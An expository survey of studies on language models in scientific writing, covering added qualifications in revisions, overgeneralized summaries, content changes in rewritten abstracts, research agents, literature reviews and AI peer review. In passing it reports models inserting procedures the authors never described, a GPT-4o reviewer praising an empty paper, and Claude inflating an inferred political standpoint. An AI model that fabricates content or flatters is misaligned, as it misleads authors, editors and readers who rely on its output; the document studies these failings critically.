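The number of qualifications the models added depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the 12 models added more qualifications than the originals contained. Asking the models to address a reviewer's likely concerns produced the most, while asking them to maximise the chance of acceptance produced far fewer. Asking for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph also prompted qualifications, bringing Astra to about 80% of the level it reached when asked to withstand review.

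The models' own criticism had an even stronger effect. After reviewing and revising a paragraph once, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra had retracted 11 to 25% of the authors' claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. Over three rounds the paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length.

### Correction and padding

A high $R_U$ can come from good criticism as well as from padding. The best sentence in the drug D example says that the trial "cannot show that people over 65 do not benefit". The labelling model would probably have counted this as an ungrounded qualification, because it states what the results do not show.

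Liao and colleagues addressed this by having two PhD students compare some of the rewrites with the full papers, without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. These rewrites came from the prompt about a reviewer's likely concerns. The students judged 58 of the authors' claims and agreed that Astra had changed 48. They agreed that 28 of these changes were warranted and 10 unnecessary. Where both considered the original claim overstated or contradicted, they found all 20 changes warranted, and where both considered it supported, they found all four changes unnecessary.

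One warranted retraction concerned a method for tracing which words influence a model's output. The authors had attributed its better scores on some datasets to those datasets being simpler. Astra replied that the comparisons didn't separate input length from other differences between the datasets. The full paper never separates them, so this was a sound interpretation that the authors had missed.

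Another paper concluded that summaries written for the journal eLife simplify more than others. Astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". The paper's readability scores do establish it, but Astra had seen only one paragraph.

The students also judged 60 added qualifications, 36 by Astra and the rest by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. The redundant qualifications were correct but added nothing new for a careful reader, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

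When Liao and colleagues deleted only the qualifications from the rewrites, two models acting as reviewers lowered the overall score by 0.82 points out of 10. Part of the drop may reflect lost content, because scores fell further when more words were deleted. Four PhD students who read Astra's versions rated the ones that answered a reviewer's likely concerns as harder to read than the polished ones, and the authors as less certain (3.38 against 4.35 out of 5). Four readers is a very small sample, but an author who lets an AI reviewer choose between drafts may well end up with the more padded one.

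### How close this comes to a direct comparison

A search of preprints found no study that compares, claim by claim, whole discussion sections written by models with those written by researchers. The search did not cover the medical database PubMed. The evidence-sheet task comes closest, since the models and the authors wrote discussion paragraphs about the same experiments.

The authors' paragraphs scored 0.38 on ungrounded qualifications, while every model except Astra scored 0.22 or less. Liao and colleagues attribute the authors' high score to knowledge that isn't in the sheet. A warning drawn from months of work on a method looks ungrounded to anyone who has only the results. Like the other models, Astra had only the sheet, but it made more ungrounded qualifications than the authors did, with at least one in every discussion paragraph.

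These scores measure only caution. A discussion paragraph that worked out an important consequence would score the same as one that repeated the results table, so the study doesn't show whose discussions interpret more.

In *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2025), models wrote introductions to papers when given the title, the abstract and a set of related works. The introductions were coherent and suitable in style, but they included too little technical detail from the cited papers and did not state the new paper's contribution precisely enough.

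### Claims that grow in summaries

Summaries show the opposite tendency. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three ways of broadening a result, which are easy to illustrate with drug D:

- "Drug D helps people sleep" is a generic claim. It applies to people in general and drops the numbers.
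- "Drug D increases the share of people who sleep over six hours" turns a past-tense result into the present tense.
- "Doctors should offer drug D to people who sleep badly" turns a finding into a recommendation.

Across all the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. For 100 clinical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those by experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, which reports on new medical research. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The models varied greatly, and summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

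Peters and Chin-Yee used a strict standard. Many scientists would accept a change of tense as ordinary style, and the evidence may justify a generic claim. The study did not assess whether it did, because it was testing faithfulness to the source. The models tested are also getting old, since the newest date from early 2025.

Even so, newer models may not fully explain the contrast with defensive writing, because both studies tested GPT-4o. When it summarised 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which contained a broad conclusion, 65 of its summaries contained one. When it revised paragraphs for peer review, it softened 15% of the authors' claims but added hardly any ungrounded qualifications. The tasks themselves probably explain part of the difference. A summary has to leave something out, and a sentence still reads well without "in this trial" or "among people under 65". A revision can be any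 length, and a request to satisfy reviewers encourages additions.

The two studies found opposite effects from asking for accuracy. In the summaries, an instruction to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request, and GPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80. In the revisions, a request for scientific accuracy made the models add qualifications. The reason for the difference is unknown because neither study gave a model both tasks on the same text. An author can't rely on asking for accuracy to get claims of the right strength.

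Caution in one place does not cancel overstatement in another. "Drug D improves sleep, although further validation is needed" overgeneralises the trial and adds a qualification with no source, so it would count against a model in both studies.

### What changes when a model rewrites an abstract

Some changes affect the content of a claim as well as its strength. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) catalogue such changes in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, a study about detecting machine-written text. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS before ChatGPT existed. Each model first compressed each abstract into bullet points and then expanded the points into a new abstract. The second step closely resembles a request to extend a set of notes, because its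 prompt contained the bullet points but not the original abstract.

Two raters compared 80 rewrites by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick with the originals and noted recurring changes. The table lists the changes that most affect meaning.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Dropped detail | The name of a laboratory method disappears |
| Altered content | A finding about Eurasians becomes one about "Europeans and East Asians" |
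| Added content | A titration procedure appears that the original never mentions |
| Added background | The hippocampus becomes "a brain region critical for learning and memory" |
| Added significance | A result ends by "shedding new light on the complex history of human migration" |
| Removed hedge | A quantity that increased "weakly" now simply increases |

The remark about the hippocampus is true, and it may be what the prompt called for, since the prompt asked for an abstract that general readers could follow. The titration procedure is more dangerous because the researchers may not have done it. It also reads like routine detail, so a tired co-author is likely to overlook it.

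The catalogue can't show how common these changes are because the raters wrote down patterns without counting them. Only one of the six patterns in the table, dropped detail, appeared in both raters' notes. Nakajima and Mizuno did, however, use software to count some of the losses across all the rewrites. On average, the models kept from 75% (Llama 4 Maverick) to 90% (Meta's Muse-Glimmer) of an abstract's numbers.

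Those averages flatter the models, because an abstract with no numbers counts as 100%, and about a third of the abstracts had none. Among abstracts that did contain numbers, the survival rate for Llama 4 Maverick works out at

$$\frac{0.748 - 0.323}{0.677} \approx 0.63$$

and the same calculation gives about 86% for Muse-Glimmer. Some of the missing numbers may have survived in another form, such as 37% for 0.37, and the bullet-point step probably increased the losses. But nearly two-thirds of the rewrites were longer than their originals, so a lack of space can't be the whole explanation. Meanwhile the average similarity between rewrite and original was at least 0.90 for every version. As with student essays, a high similarity score is compatible with changes that matter a great deal to the author.

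### What collections of papers can show

Experiments like these show what models do to a given text. Studies of published papers show how scientific writing has changed, but it is harder to tell from them why. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, analysed 69,209 health informatics papers and used a classifier to identify those probably written with a model's help. These papers covered fewer topics each, and their titles and abstracts were closer to the typical language of those topics. They also cited more references, from a wider range of topics.

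Feng and colleagues suggest two explanations for the narrower focus. Models may help authors say clearly where their work belongs, or they may make different papers sound alike. The selection method could also explain it. The classifier was trained on abstracts that a model had rewritten. If such abstracts sound typical of their field, the classifier may select typical-sounding abstracts regardless of who wrote them. The groups also differed in other ways, such as where the first authors worked. None of this shows that a model narrowed anyone's ideas, and a paper can report a new result in wholly conventional language.

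In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) compared about 37,000 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT. Formal words such as "utilize" had become more common, and plain ones such as "use" less common. When they had GPT-3.5 Turbo improve 3,000 passages from the earlier papers, many of the same changes in general vocabulary appeared. Rewriting by a language model can therefore produce this shift in style, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the shift in the published papers came from such rewriting.

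Miletić and Falk also asked 20 researchers to compare 200 of the rewritten passages, mostly from introductions, with their originals. The researchers tended to prefer the rewrites, by an average of 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for excitement on a scale where 2 is a strong preference. The difference for trustworthiness was only 0.08 and could be chance. The researchers judged how the passages read, not whether the rewrites kept the content, and a rewrite can make a sentence clearer by deleting a qualifier such as "weakly".

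This result doesn't conflict with readers' dislike of Astra's qualifications. Miletić and Falk compared human originals with versions lightly improved by an old model, whereas Liao and colleagues compared two versions by a new model, and their readers preferred the polished one.

### What authors must supply and check

The author has to supply any interpretation that depends on knowledge from outside the results. A model can still contribute to a discussion, as Astra's point about dataset length shows, but it needs far more than a table and an instruction to discuss it. An evidence sheet like the one Liao and colleagues used is a good start because it includes the comparisons that went badly. The author should then add back the explanations they favour, the rivals they considered and the evidence for each, and also include failed attempts and known weaknesses of the method. For drug D, a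 note that nobody counted the leftover tablets would let a model write a true and specific limitation instead of the generic one it might otherwise write.

It also helps to ask for criticism separately from revision. An author can ask for a list of objections, along with the result each one rests on, and decide which to accept. If they ask instead for a revision that will survive review, they have to find the model's objections within their own rewritten sentences. For help with language alone, they can ask the model to "polish this", which added the least caution of the requests Liao and colleagues tested. Many writers use these tools for language help. In de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026), *How Software Engineering Students Use LLMs to Write Research Papers*, most of the 146 students who disclosed their use described help with grammar, clarity and presentation, though some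 worried about distorted meaning.

Whatever the request, some sentences in the draft need a check against a specific source.

| Sentence in the draft | What to check it against |
|---|---|
| "Drug D improves sleep." | Who took part, and whether the claim should stay in the past tense |
| "Older people clear the drug faster." | An experiment that measured this |
| "These results alone do not establish a benefit." | The rest of the paper, which the model may not have seen |
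| "Participants wore the trackers for two weeks." | The laboratory records |
| "Earlier trials found similar effects." | The cited papers themselves |

Checking each sentence of the draft against the notes won't reveal dropped details, so the author also has to check the notes against the draft. Each number, method and hedge in the notes should appear in the draft unless the author chose to leave it out.

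## Literature reviews and research reports

A report on one trial has one set of results to interpret, but a literature review covers many papers, and its most useful claims are usually about how those papers relate to one another. A model can restate every paper accurately without explaining how they relate.

Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer (2024), in *LLMs4Synthesis*, define scientific synthesis as combining the main insights of several papers into a coherent answer to a research question, and they contrast this with summarising each source individually. Write $T_1, \ldots, T_n$ for the papers and $K$ for shared knowledge. A synthesis claim is then one that

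$$T_1 \wedge \cdots \wedge T_n \wedge K$$

supports but that no single $T_i \wedge K$ supports. A comparison of two papers' figures is usually a derived consequence, while an explanation of why the papers disagree is an interpretation. A claim that nobody has studied something is riskier than either, because it also depends on papers the review left out.

The prompt that Babaei Giglou and colleagues used could discourage such claims. It asks a model to integrate five abstracts in at most 200 words, cite a paper for every claim and include no additional information. A conflict between two papers appears in neither abstract, so a cautious model might leave it out as additional information. The limit also allows an average of only 40 words per paper, which a plain description would easily use up.

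### Three trials that disagree

Suppose two more teams test drug D. Trial A is the trial described earlier, and all the figures are invented, including the doses.

| | Trial A | Trial B | Trial C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in each group | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Share over 65 | 20% | 80% | None |
| Dose | 10 mg | 5 mg | 10 mg |
| Slept over six hours on drug D | 60% | 49% | 64% |
| Slept over six hours on placebo | 45% | 45% | 45% |

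A model asked to review the three trials might write any of these passages.

| Kind of review | Text |
|---|---|
| List | Trial A found that drug D helped people sleep longer. Trial B found no clear benefit in a mostly older group. Trial C found a large benefit in younger adults. |
| Comparison | The benefit was 15 points in trial A and 19 in trial C, but only 4 in trial B, which had the most older people and used half the dose. |
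| Explanation | Either age or dose could explain the weak result in trial B. The only older people who took the full dose were in trial A, and there were too few of them to settle the question. |

The list contains no synthesis claims, so a reader may notice that the trials disagree but gets little help in working out why. The comparison follows from the figures by subtraction and identifies the two differences most likely to matter. Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between trials B and C, since its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 25 points.

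The explanation leaves open whether the trials' results differed because of age or dose, and both fit the numbers. If drug D adds 19 points in people under 65 and nothing in older people, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 19 ≈ 15 points in trial A, 0.2 × 19 ≈ 4 in trial B and 19 in trial C, which matches the results. Dose also fits, because the benefit was 15 and 19 points in the two trials at 10 mg, a difference well within chance, and 4 points in the trial at 5 mg. A review that concluded that drug D works only in younger people would be making an unsupported addition, even if it reported every figure correctly.

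### How research agents work

A research agent is a system in which a language model searches for sources, reads them and writes a report with citations. Several companies sell one under the name "deep research". Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, divide the process into interaction, investigation and synthesis. During interaction, the agent may ask the user to clarify the request. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the investigation loop in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*. The agent sends a query to a search engine, gets back titles, addresses and short extracts, opens some of the pages, and repeats this until it ends the search. During synthesis, it writes the report from what it has collected.

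Interpretation can be lost at each stage of producing a report. If a user asks whether drug D works and the agent doesn't ask for whom, the report may never discuss older people. Fan and colleagues found that better clarifying questions correlated with better reports, but this doesn't show that the questions improved the reports. If the search finds trials A and C but misses the conflicting trial B, the report has no conflict to explain.

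Reading is a less obvious weak point. In *DR³-Eval*, Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built an agent whose main model coordinates two helpers, one that searches and one that reads long files. The helpers return only highly condensed summaries. This keeps the main model's context short, but a helper might reduce trial B to "no clear benefit". The main model would then have neither the dose nor the ages, so it couldn't explain the conflict however well it reasoned. The design could plausibly cause this loss, but none of the study's scores measures it separately.

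Fan and colleagues report that agents writing reports rely on a few sources and often recycle the same content across sections with superficial changes of wording. To measure this, they had GPT-4o compare up to 30 pairs of paragraphs per report and score each pair from 0 to 4, where 4 means no overlap. The average scores of four commercial agents ranged from 3.15 to 3.71. A report can score this high and still repeat itself, since it would average 3.5 if one pair in eight were a complete repeat and the rest didn't overlap at all.

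### Depth, coverage and citations

Language models assigned all the scores in this table, and human experts checked only samples of the judging. The two studies may have tested different versions of the same product.

| Research agent | Insight (0–4), Fan and colleagues | Comprehensiveness (0–4), same study | Analytical soundness (1–10), DEER | Information integrity (up to 10), DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
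| OpenAI | 3.01 | 3.57 | 5.33 | 6.97 |
| Gemini | 3.22 | 3.65 | 5.56 | 5.90 |
| Qwen | 3.38 | 3.80 | 4.80 | 6.44 |
| Perplexity | 2.96 | 3.16 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | 5.31 | 5.96 |
| WebThinker | – | – | 4.74 | 6.09 |

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on 50 report-writing tasks that experts adapted from difficult exam questions. Every agent scored lower on insight than on comprehensiveness, and lower on analytical soundness than on information integrity, which reflects how well the evidence supports a report's claims.

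That pattern suggests that agents collect material better than they analyse it, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and adjusted its instructions until its scores for 120 reports came close to those of three experts. On those reports, its quality scores still differed from the experts' by an average of 0.72 points. The gaps between insight and comprehensiveness are all smaller, at 0.20 to 0.56. Averaging over 100 reports evens out random errors, but it wouldn't correct a judge that consistently scores coverage too high.

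Qwen's results are another reason for caution. Of the three companies' agents in both studies, Qwen came first for insight in one and last for analytical soundness in the other. Some of the researchers behind the favourable result work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and they tuned their judge on Qwen reports.

Han and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to score analysis against a fixed list of criteria and expert notes for each task. On 45 reports, five LLM judges using this method had an average correlation of 0.73 with expert ratings, compared with 0.81 between the experts. The integrity scores come from a separate procedure in which GPT-5-mini checks claims against their sources, so a 5.33 for analysis and a 6.97 for integrity are not on the same scale.

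Comparing the same model with and without search avoids that problem.

| Model and set-up | Analytical soundness | Information integrity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning only | 6.21 | 2.11 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 6.05 | 5.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning only | 5.70 | 2.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning and search | 5.14 | 6.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, research agent | 5.31 | 5.96 |

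Search made the reports far better supported and their analysis slightly worse. Han and colleagues suggest that material from many sources can make a report's argument less clear. A tidy argument may also be easier to write without evidence that complicates it. For example, a model that had read only trial C could explain very clearly why drug D works.

Xie and colleagues varied how much material an agent had to search. They gave it 100 tasks, each with a user's own files and a fixed collection of web pages, and ran it with eight models. The larger collections contained more irrelevant and misleading pages. As the collection grew from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens, the share of necessary sources that Claude Sonnet 4 cited fell from 64.7% to 48.5%, while its depth score rose from 70.7 to 72.0 out of 100. All eight models cited fewer of the necessary sources in the largest collection, but no model's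 depth score changed by more than 1.3 points. Depth scores in the largest collection ranged from 58.0 for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 72.1 for GLM-4.7.

The scoring method probably explains why depth scores held up. GPT-5.1 judged depth from the question, the report and a rubric, without the sources, so it had no way to tell whether a report had overlooked trial B. Four experts also reviewed 50 of the reports, and Xie and colleagues describe the experts' agreement with the automatic scores as strong. But an expert who sees only a report could miss the same omission.

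Yu and colleagues come closest to measuring whether agents deal with conflicting sources. They ran two open systems on 100 tasks each and had GPT-5 label errors in records of the agents' actions. One label covers overlooking a contradiction or relying too heavily on one source.

| Error | Open Deep Research, with GPT-5 | Step Deep Research, with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected contradiction or biased sourcing | 10 of 100 | 23 of 100 |
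| Claims without support in the sources | 25 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Drift from the original request | 51 of 100 | 7 of 100 |

The counts for neglected contradictions may understate the problem, because they leave out cases where an agent never found the conflicting trial. In Open Deep Research, nine of the ten reports with this error also made unsupported claims, a much higher rate than among its reports in general. Step Deep Research showed no such link. The systems differed in both model and design, so the study can't show which caused the differences in their results. The study also doesn't score depth.

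### How the choice of papers shapes a review

In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) looked at the content of machine-written reviews more closely than any of these benchmarks do. They compared six versions of a review on how food systems become more sustainable, written mainly with Claude. They knew the subject and judged the texts by reading them rather than scoring them.

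Two of the researchers agreed on the 31 most relevant papers from a collection of 280, and Claude chose its own 31. Only six papers were on both lists, while two random lists would share about three (31 × 31 / 280). Claude then wrote a 1,500-word review from each list, using the same prompt.

The review based on Claude's selection was mainstream and politically neutral. Claude sorted the papers into categories but didn't connect them, and treated strong and weak studies alike. One sentence reported that a paper "identifies how learning and innovation networks" help sustainable farming gain ground, which gives the paper's topic but not its finding. A writer covering 31 papers in about 48 words each has to decide which of the 465 possible pairwise relationships matter, and Claude mostly avoided deciding.

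The review based on the researchers' selection of papers was much more critical of the dominant theory and paid more attention to power and colonial history than the review based on Claude's selection. Lahlou and colleagues think this is because the researchers' list included more work from outside mainstream Western research. They compared only one review from each list, so some of the difference could be chance variation between runs. But the effect of selection is clear in one case. The review from Claude's list called for future research on power and the experiences of the Global South, which had already been studied in papers that were on the researchers' list but missing from Claude's.

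The second review left out 11 of the 31 papers, and one researcher spent eight hours finding and adding them. It also correctly reported that nature conservation provided less than 10% of income for 81% of participating Dutch farms, then questioned whether market-based change was viable. In the original paper, those figures were part of a discussion of how essential subsidies had been, so checking the numbers alone wouldn't have revealed the change in meaning.

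### Prompts for comparison and standpoint

Lahlou and colleagues say that prompting can fix most of these problems if the user knows the field well enough to notice them. They did not run a controlled test of particular prompts. The nearest thing to one is a single chat in which Claude compared its second review with a version the researchers had edited, then listed ways to improve its own. These included emphasizing contradictions, setting theories against one another and asking who benefits from change. Lahlou asked Claude to apply them.

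The changes went well beyond analysis. Claude merged the two reviews into a text of 8,847 words, more than twice the intended length, and suggested that radical change might require land occupations and food riots. Later versions added subjects that the papers hardly covered, such as gender. Lahlou had to ask Claude to tone the review down because it went further than his own views. He had never stated a standpoint, so Claude apparently inferred one from his edits and exaggerated it.

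Narrower instructions might do better. For drug D, a user could write:

- "Which of these trials disagree, and about what?"
- "For each disagreement, list what differs between the trials and say which differences could explain it."
- "Write for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe drug D to a 70-year-old."

The last of these specifies a reader and a decision but leaves the conclusion open. Assigning a standpoint, such as "argue that drug D works", would invite the one-sided additions that sycophancy already encourages. Babaei Giglou and colleagues had already used an instruction to compare in their prompt for reviews of methods, which included "compare and integrate the methodologies".

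None of the studies in this section tests these three prompts. A fair test would run each prompt several times on the same papers, alongside a plain request for a review, and count the supported synthesis claims. Because a request for controversies could lead a model to invent one, the test should also include a set of trials whose results agree, for which a good review would report no controversy.

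### Readers who want a neutral summary

Many readers may want the kind of plain overview that Lahlou and colleagues criticise. Claude made this case in the chat, saying that a descriptive review suits newcomers and people who need a broad picture. It also pointed out that the researchers' edited version was denser and assumed more knowledge. That version was about 3,300 words, more than double the length of the original. A review can also contain too much interpretation for its purpose. The researchers concede that one of their additions, a concept Lahlou had invented, belonged in a discussion section and not in a review.

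They answer that the seemingly neutral review favoured the established theory. This is persuasive about selection, since anyone who picks 31 papers out of 280 has to decide what matters, whatever the review's tone. It is less persuasive as a general account of language models, because the same model wrote a critical review when it had different papers.

A review can compare papers, rather than only summarize each one, and still be neutral. The comparison of the three drug D trials takes no side, and a newcomer needs it more than an expert does, because an expert might notice unaided that trial B used half the dose. Readers who want neutrality could reasonably object to advice on whether to take the drug, but not to a statement that the trials disagree. However, even an excellent machine-written review doesn't give researchers who need to learn a field the knowledge they would have gained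 by reading the papers.

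## Peer reviews written from the paper under review

Unlike a literature review, a peer review concerns a single paper, which its authors have already described. Authors and editors need to learn something about the paper that isn't already in it, so another description isn't enough. Peer review therefore tests interpretation more directly than a request such as "expand this", which a model can satisfy by restating the text.

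Restatement can still pass for criticism, because many papers discuss their own limitations. Suppose the paper on the drug D trial lists recruitment at a single hospital as a limitation. A model asked for the paper's weaknesses might write any of the following sentences.

| Kind of criticism | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Stated limitation | All the participants came from one hospital. |
| Stock criticism | The paper would benefit from a larger and more diverse sample. |
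| Inferred limitation | With about 20 older people in each group, the trial cannot show whether the drug helps people over 65. |

The first sentence is a true criticism, but the authors had already made it in the paper. Sem-Detect's labels wouldn't separate it from the third sentence, since both read as evaluation. Repeating a stated limitation can still be useful if the reviewer adds something, for example by arguing that the limitation undermines the main conclusion more than the authors admit.

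### Limitations the authors had already stated

In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 500 papers whose authors had described the limitations of their work. All had been submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. GPT-4o reviewed the papers under four headings, including reasons for rejection. The researchers then compared the key points in each review with those in the authors' descriptions of limitations. The overlap was 4.5 times as high for GPT-4o's reviews as for the human reviews. Reviews by three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen 2.5 72B, also overlapped with the authors' descriptions more than the human reviews did.

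For example, the NEFTune paper, which is about training language models with added noise, conceded that it relied on one main benchmark, tested few of the largest models, mostly used fixed settings and couldn't fully explain why the method works. GPT-4o's review listed the same four weaknesses. It added remarks, such as that practitioners may hesitate to adopt a method they don't understand, that would apply to any unexplained method.

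Ye and colleagues conclude that the models depend heavily on the paper's content and lack some independent critical thinking. The comparison can't fully establish this, because a model could notice an obvious limitation by itself. Human reviewers may also see little point in repeating limitations the authors have already admitted. And if GPT-4o's reviews made more points than the human ones, they had more chances to match the authors' list. A better test would be to have the model review each paper with and without its limitations section, then count how many of the authors' points disappear when the section is removed.

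Whatever the cause, authors could exploit the habit. Ye and colleagues describe an author who admits that an experiment is missing, runs it while the paper is under review, and has the results ready when a reviewer points out the omission.

The models in this test are now about two years old. None of the newer studies in this section repeats the test, so they don't show how often current models do the same. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from a study cited in *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), in which language models drew more than half of their criticisms from a paper's appendix. Appendices sometimes include a paper's limitations, but they also include extra results and technical details that a careful reviewer should read.

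### Criticisms that fit any paper

Ye and colleagues also gave their GPT-4o reviewer an empty paper, and it praised the "novel methodology" and called the paper well written. Two other reviewing systems detected that the paper was empty. This is an extreme version of the test for empty commentary, since a sentence that a model can write without a paper can't be specific to the paper under review.

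Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, looked for a less obvious form of the problem. They had three models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, in the version human reviewers saw. They searched the weaknesses and suggestions fields of these reviews for stock phrases, such as requests for "real-world datasets" or an analysis of "hyperparameter sensitivity" (how much the results depend on the chosen settings).

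| Reviewer | Reviews containing a given stock phrase | Average length in words | References to numbered tables per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 9 to 37 of 50 | 1,893 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2 to 24 of 50 | 2,579 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 | 0 to 8 of 50 | 3,447 | 34.5 |
| People | At most 14 of 192 | 454 | 0.5 |

The most common phrase appeared in 74% of Llama's reviews, 16% of GPT-5's and 7% of the human ones. But GPT-5's reviews were over seven times as long as the human reviews, so they had far more room for a stock phrase. They may well have contained fewer stock phrases per word than the human reviews did.

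Llama's figure also calls for caution. Fichtl and colleagues present the count as an analysis of Llama's generic criticisms, so they may have chosen phrases that Llama uses often. A stock criticism can also be correct, because some papers do need more datasets. And a model can avoid all of these phrases and still make a generic point in the paper's own vocabulary. GPT-5's references to tables make its criticisms easier to check, but a restatement can cite a table too.

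Even so, the models differ too much to support a general claim that language models write generic reviews. That claim fits Llama 4 Scout fairly well and GPT-5 poorly. If next-word prediction itself produced the stock phrases, all three models should use them heavily, since all three work that way. The cause is more likely to be size, training or the way a model uses the prompt, and this comparison can't separate those. Claims about what language models *can* do should rest on the best of them, but the reviews authors actually receive depend on which models reviewers use, and a reviewer with a small free model may get something like Llama's reviews.

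The models also padded their reviews in different ways. The ICLR form has a field for ethical concerns, where the reviewer can answer that no ethics review is needed. Llama usually gave that short answer. Qwen's typical answer was over 1,000 characters long, restating the conference's ethics policy and explaining why the paper raised no concerns. Llama did worse than Qwen on papers from *Nature Communications*, where five of its 31 reviews broke down into strings of brief compliments, including one that ended with 64 in a row. Training Qwen to be brief about ethics would not fix Llama's compliments or its stock criticisms.

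### Similar criticisms across reviews

An editor who asks for three reviews hopes that the reviewers will notice different problems. Gusev measured whether this still happens, using a language model to list the criticisms in each review and to match them only if they state the same problem in the same part of the paper. If reviews $A$ and $B$ raise the sets of problems $G_A$ and $G_B$, their overlap is

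$$o(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{\min(|G_A|, |G_B|)}$$

If one reviewer of the drug D trial raises four problems and another raises six, with one in common, the overlap is 1 in 4, or 25%.

At ICLR, the average overlap between reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Each reviewer raised about as many problems as before, but three reviews together contained 19.0 different problems on average, down from 19.9. A third review added 5.46 new problems to the first two, down from 6.12.

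Gusev then used a detector of machine-written text to test whether language models might be involved. Two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped more than two unflagged ones, by 3.0 percentage points at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 and by 4.5 points in 2026 and 2027. Shared style explains only part of this difference, because overlap rose by just 0.9 points when a model rewrote pairs of older human reviews from outlines of their points.

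These results don't show that language models caused the rise. Overlap also grew between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%, a rise of 3.7 points compared with 9.3 for all pairs. Some of the unflagged reviewers may have used a model undetected. The detector also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished, so a flag doesn't mean that a model supplied the criticisms. Language models wrote all of the study's code and text under human supervision. Other models that repeated the extraction and matching on a sample found the same pattern, but they may share some of the same errors.

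Overlap can be useful, since three reviewers who find the same fatal flaw give the editor strong evidence. It is less useful if all three took the point from the authors' limitations section. Models copying from that section could explain some of the overlap between flagged reviews. Someone could test this with Gusev's data by marking which shared problems the authors had already stated.

### Limitations the authors had not stated

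To test whether a model can go beyond a paper's authors, a researcher needs to know what is wrong with the paper. For *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) created the problems themselves. They had GPT-4o edit 500 papers on language technology, for instance by deleting an important comparison or replacing a suitable dataset with an unsuitable one. Human experts chose which changes made sense for each paper and checked the results, which gave 1,000 examples. A second set contains 1,000 ICLR 2025 papers with the limitations that human reviewers raised.

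The edited papers are a good test of inference because the authors could not have stated a flaw that someone introduced later. Xu and colleagues report that the systems they tested had difficulty giving constructive, actionable feedback, and that searching the literature helped. The task is easier than an ordinary review in one respect, because the prompt specifies which aspect of the paper to examine, such as its experimental design.

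Stock criticisms are a problem for this design. A model that asks every author for more comparisons will appear to detect each comparison that an experimenter deletes. The remedy is to have the model review the original paper too, and to measure

$$P(\text{criticism} \mid \text{flaw planted}) - P(\text{criticism} \mid \text{original paper})$$

If requests for more comparisons appear in a model's reviews of 70% of edited papers and 70% of originals, the difference is zero and the model has not detected the edits.

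Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, built a system that tries to separate stated limitations from inferred ones. One copy of a model extracts the limitations the authors state, a second infers others from the methods, and a third writes as a peer reviewer. In the fullest version, a fourth looks for problems by comparing the paper with related work. A final copy merges the lists and labels each limitation as author-stated, inferred, peer-review-derived or cited. The label "peer-review-derived" is misleading because those limitations come from a model imitating a reviewer, not from a real review.

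The labels would help an editor, who could skip the limitations the authors had admitted and check the inferred ones. But although the system was designed to go beyond what the authors said, in the final step the model is instructed to prioritise limitations they mention and to include others only if they add value.

The researchers tested the system on 2,700 papers from NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, after removing the limitations their authors had stated. They compared its output with a combined list of the limitations that authors and human reviewers had raised. With GPT-4o mini, the full system covered 64.9% of the list, compared with 49.4% for a plain prompt. With Llama 3 8B, a three-part version raised coverage from 62.0% to 66.5%.

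These scores don't separate stated from inferred limitations, but the make-up of the lists gives a rough lower bound on how many inferred ones the system found. The lists averaged 19 items, of which the authors had stated at most about seven. Coverage of 64.9% is about 12 items, so even if the system found all seven of the authors' points, it must also have found about five of the 12 that only reviewers had raised.

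That result is encouraging, but the measure is easy to score well on. It checks whether two limitations are similar, so a stock request for more datasets will match the lists of many papers. This may be why Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, beat GPT-4o mini by over 12 points when both were given a plain prompt. The measure also doesn't penalize false criticisms. About 37% of the limitations from Llama's three-part system matched something on the lists, and the rest could be new insights or mistakes. Al Azher and colleagues also claim that plainly prompted models usually repeat what authors have stated. Their main experiment can't test this, because it hides the authors' stated limitations from the model.

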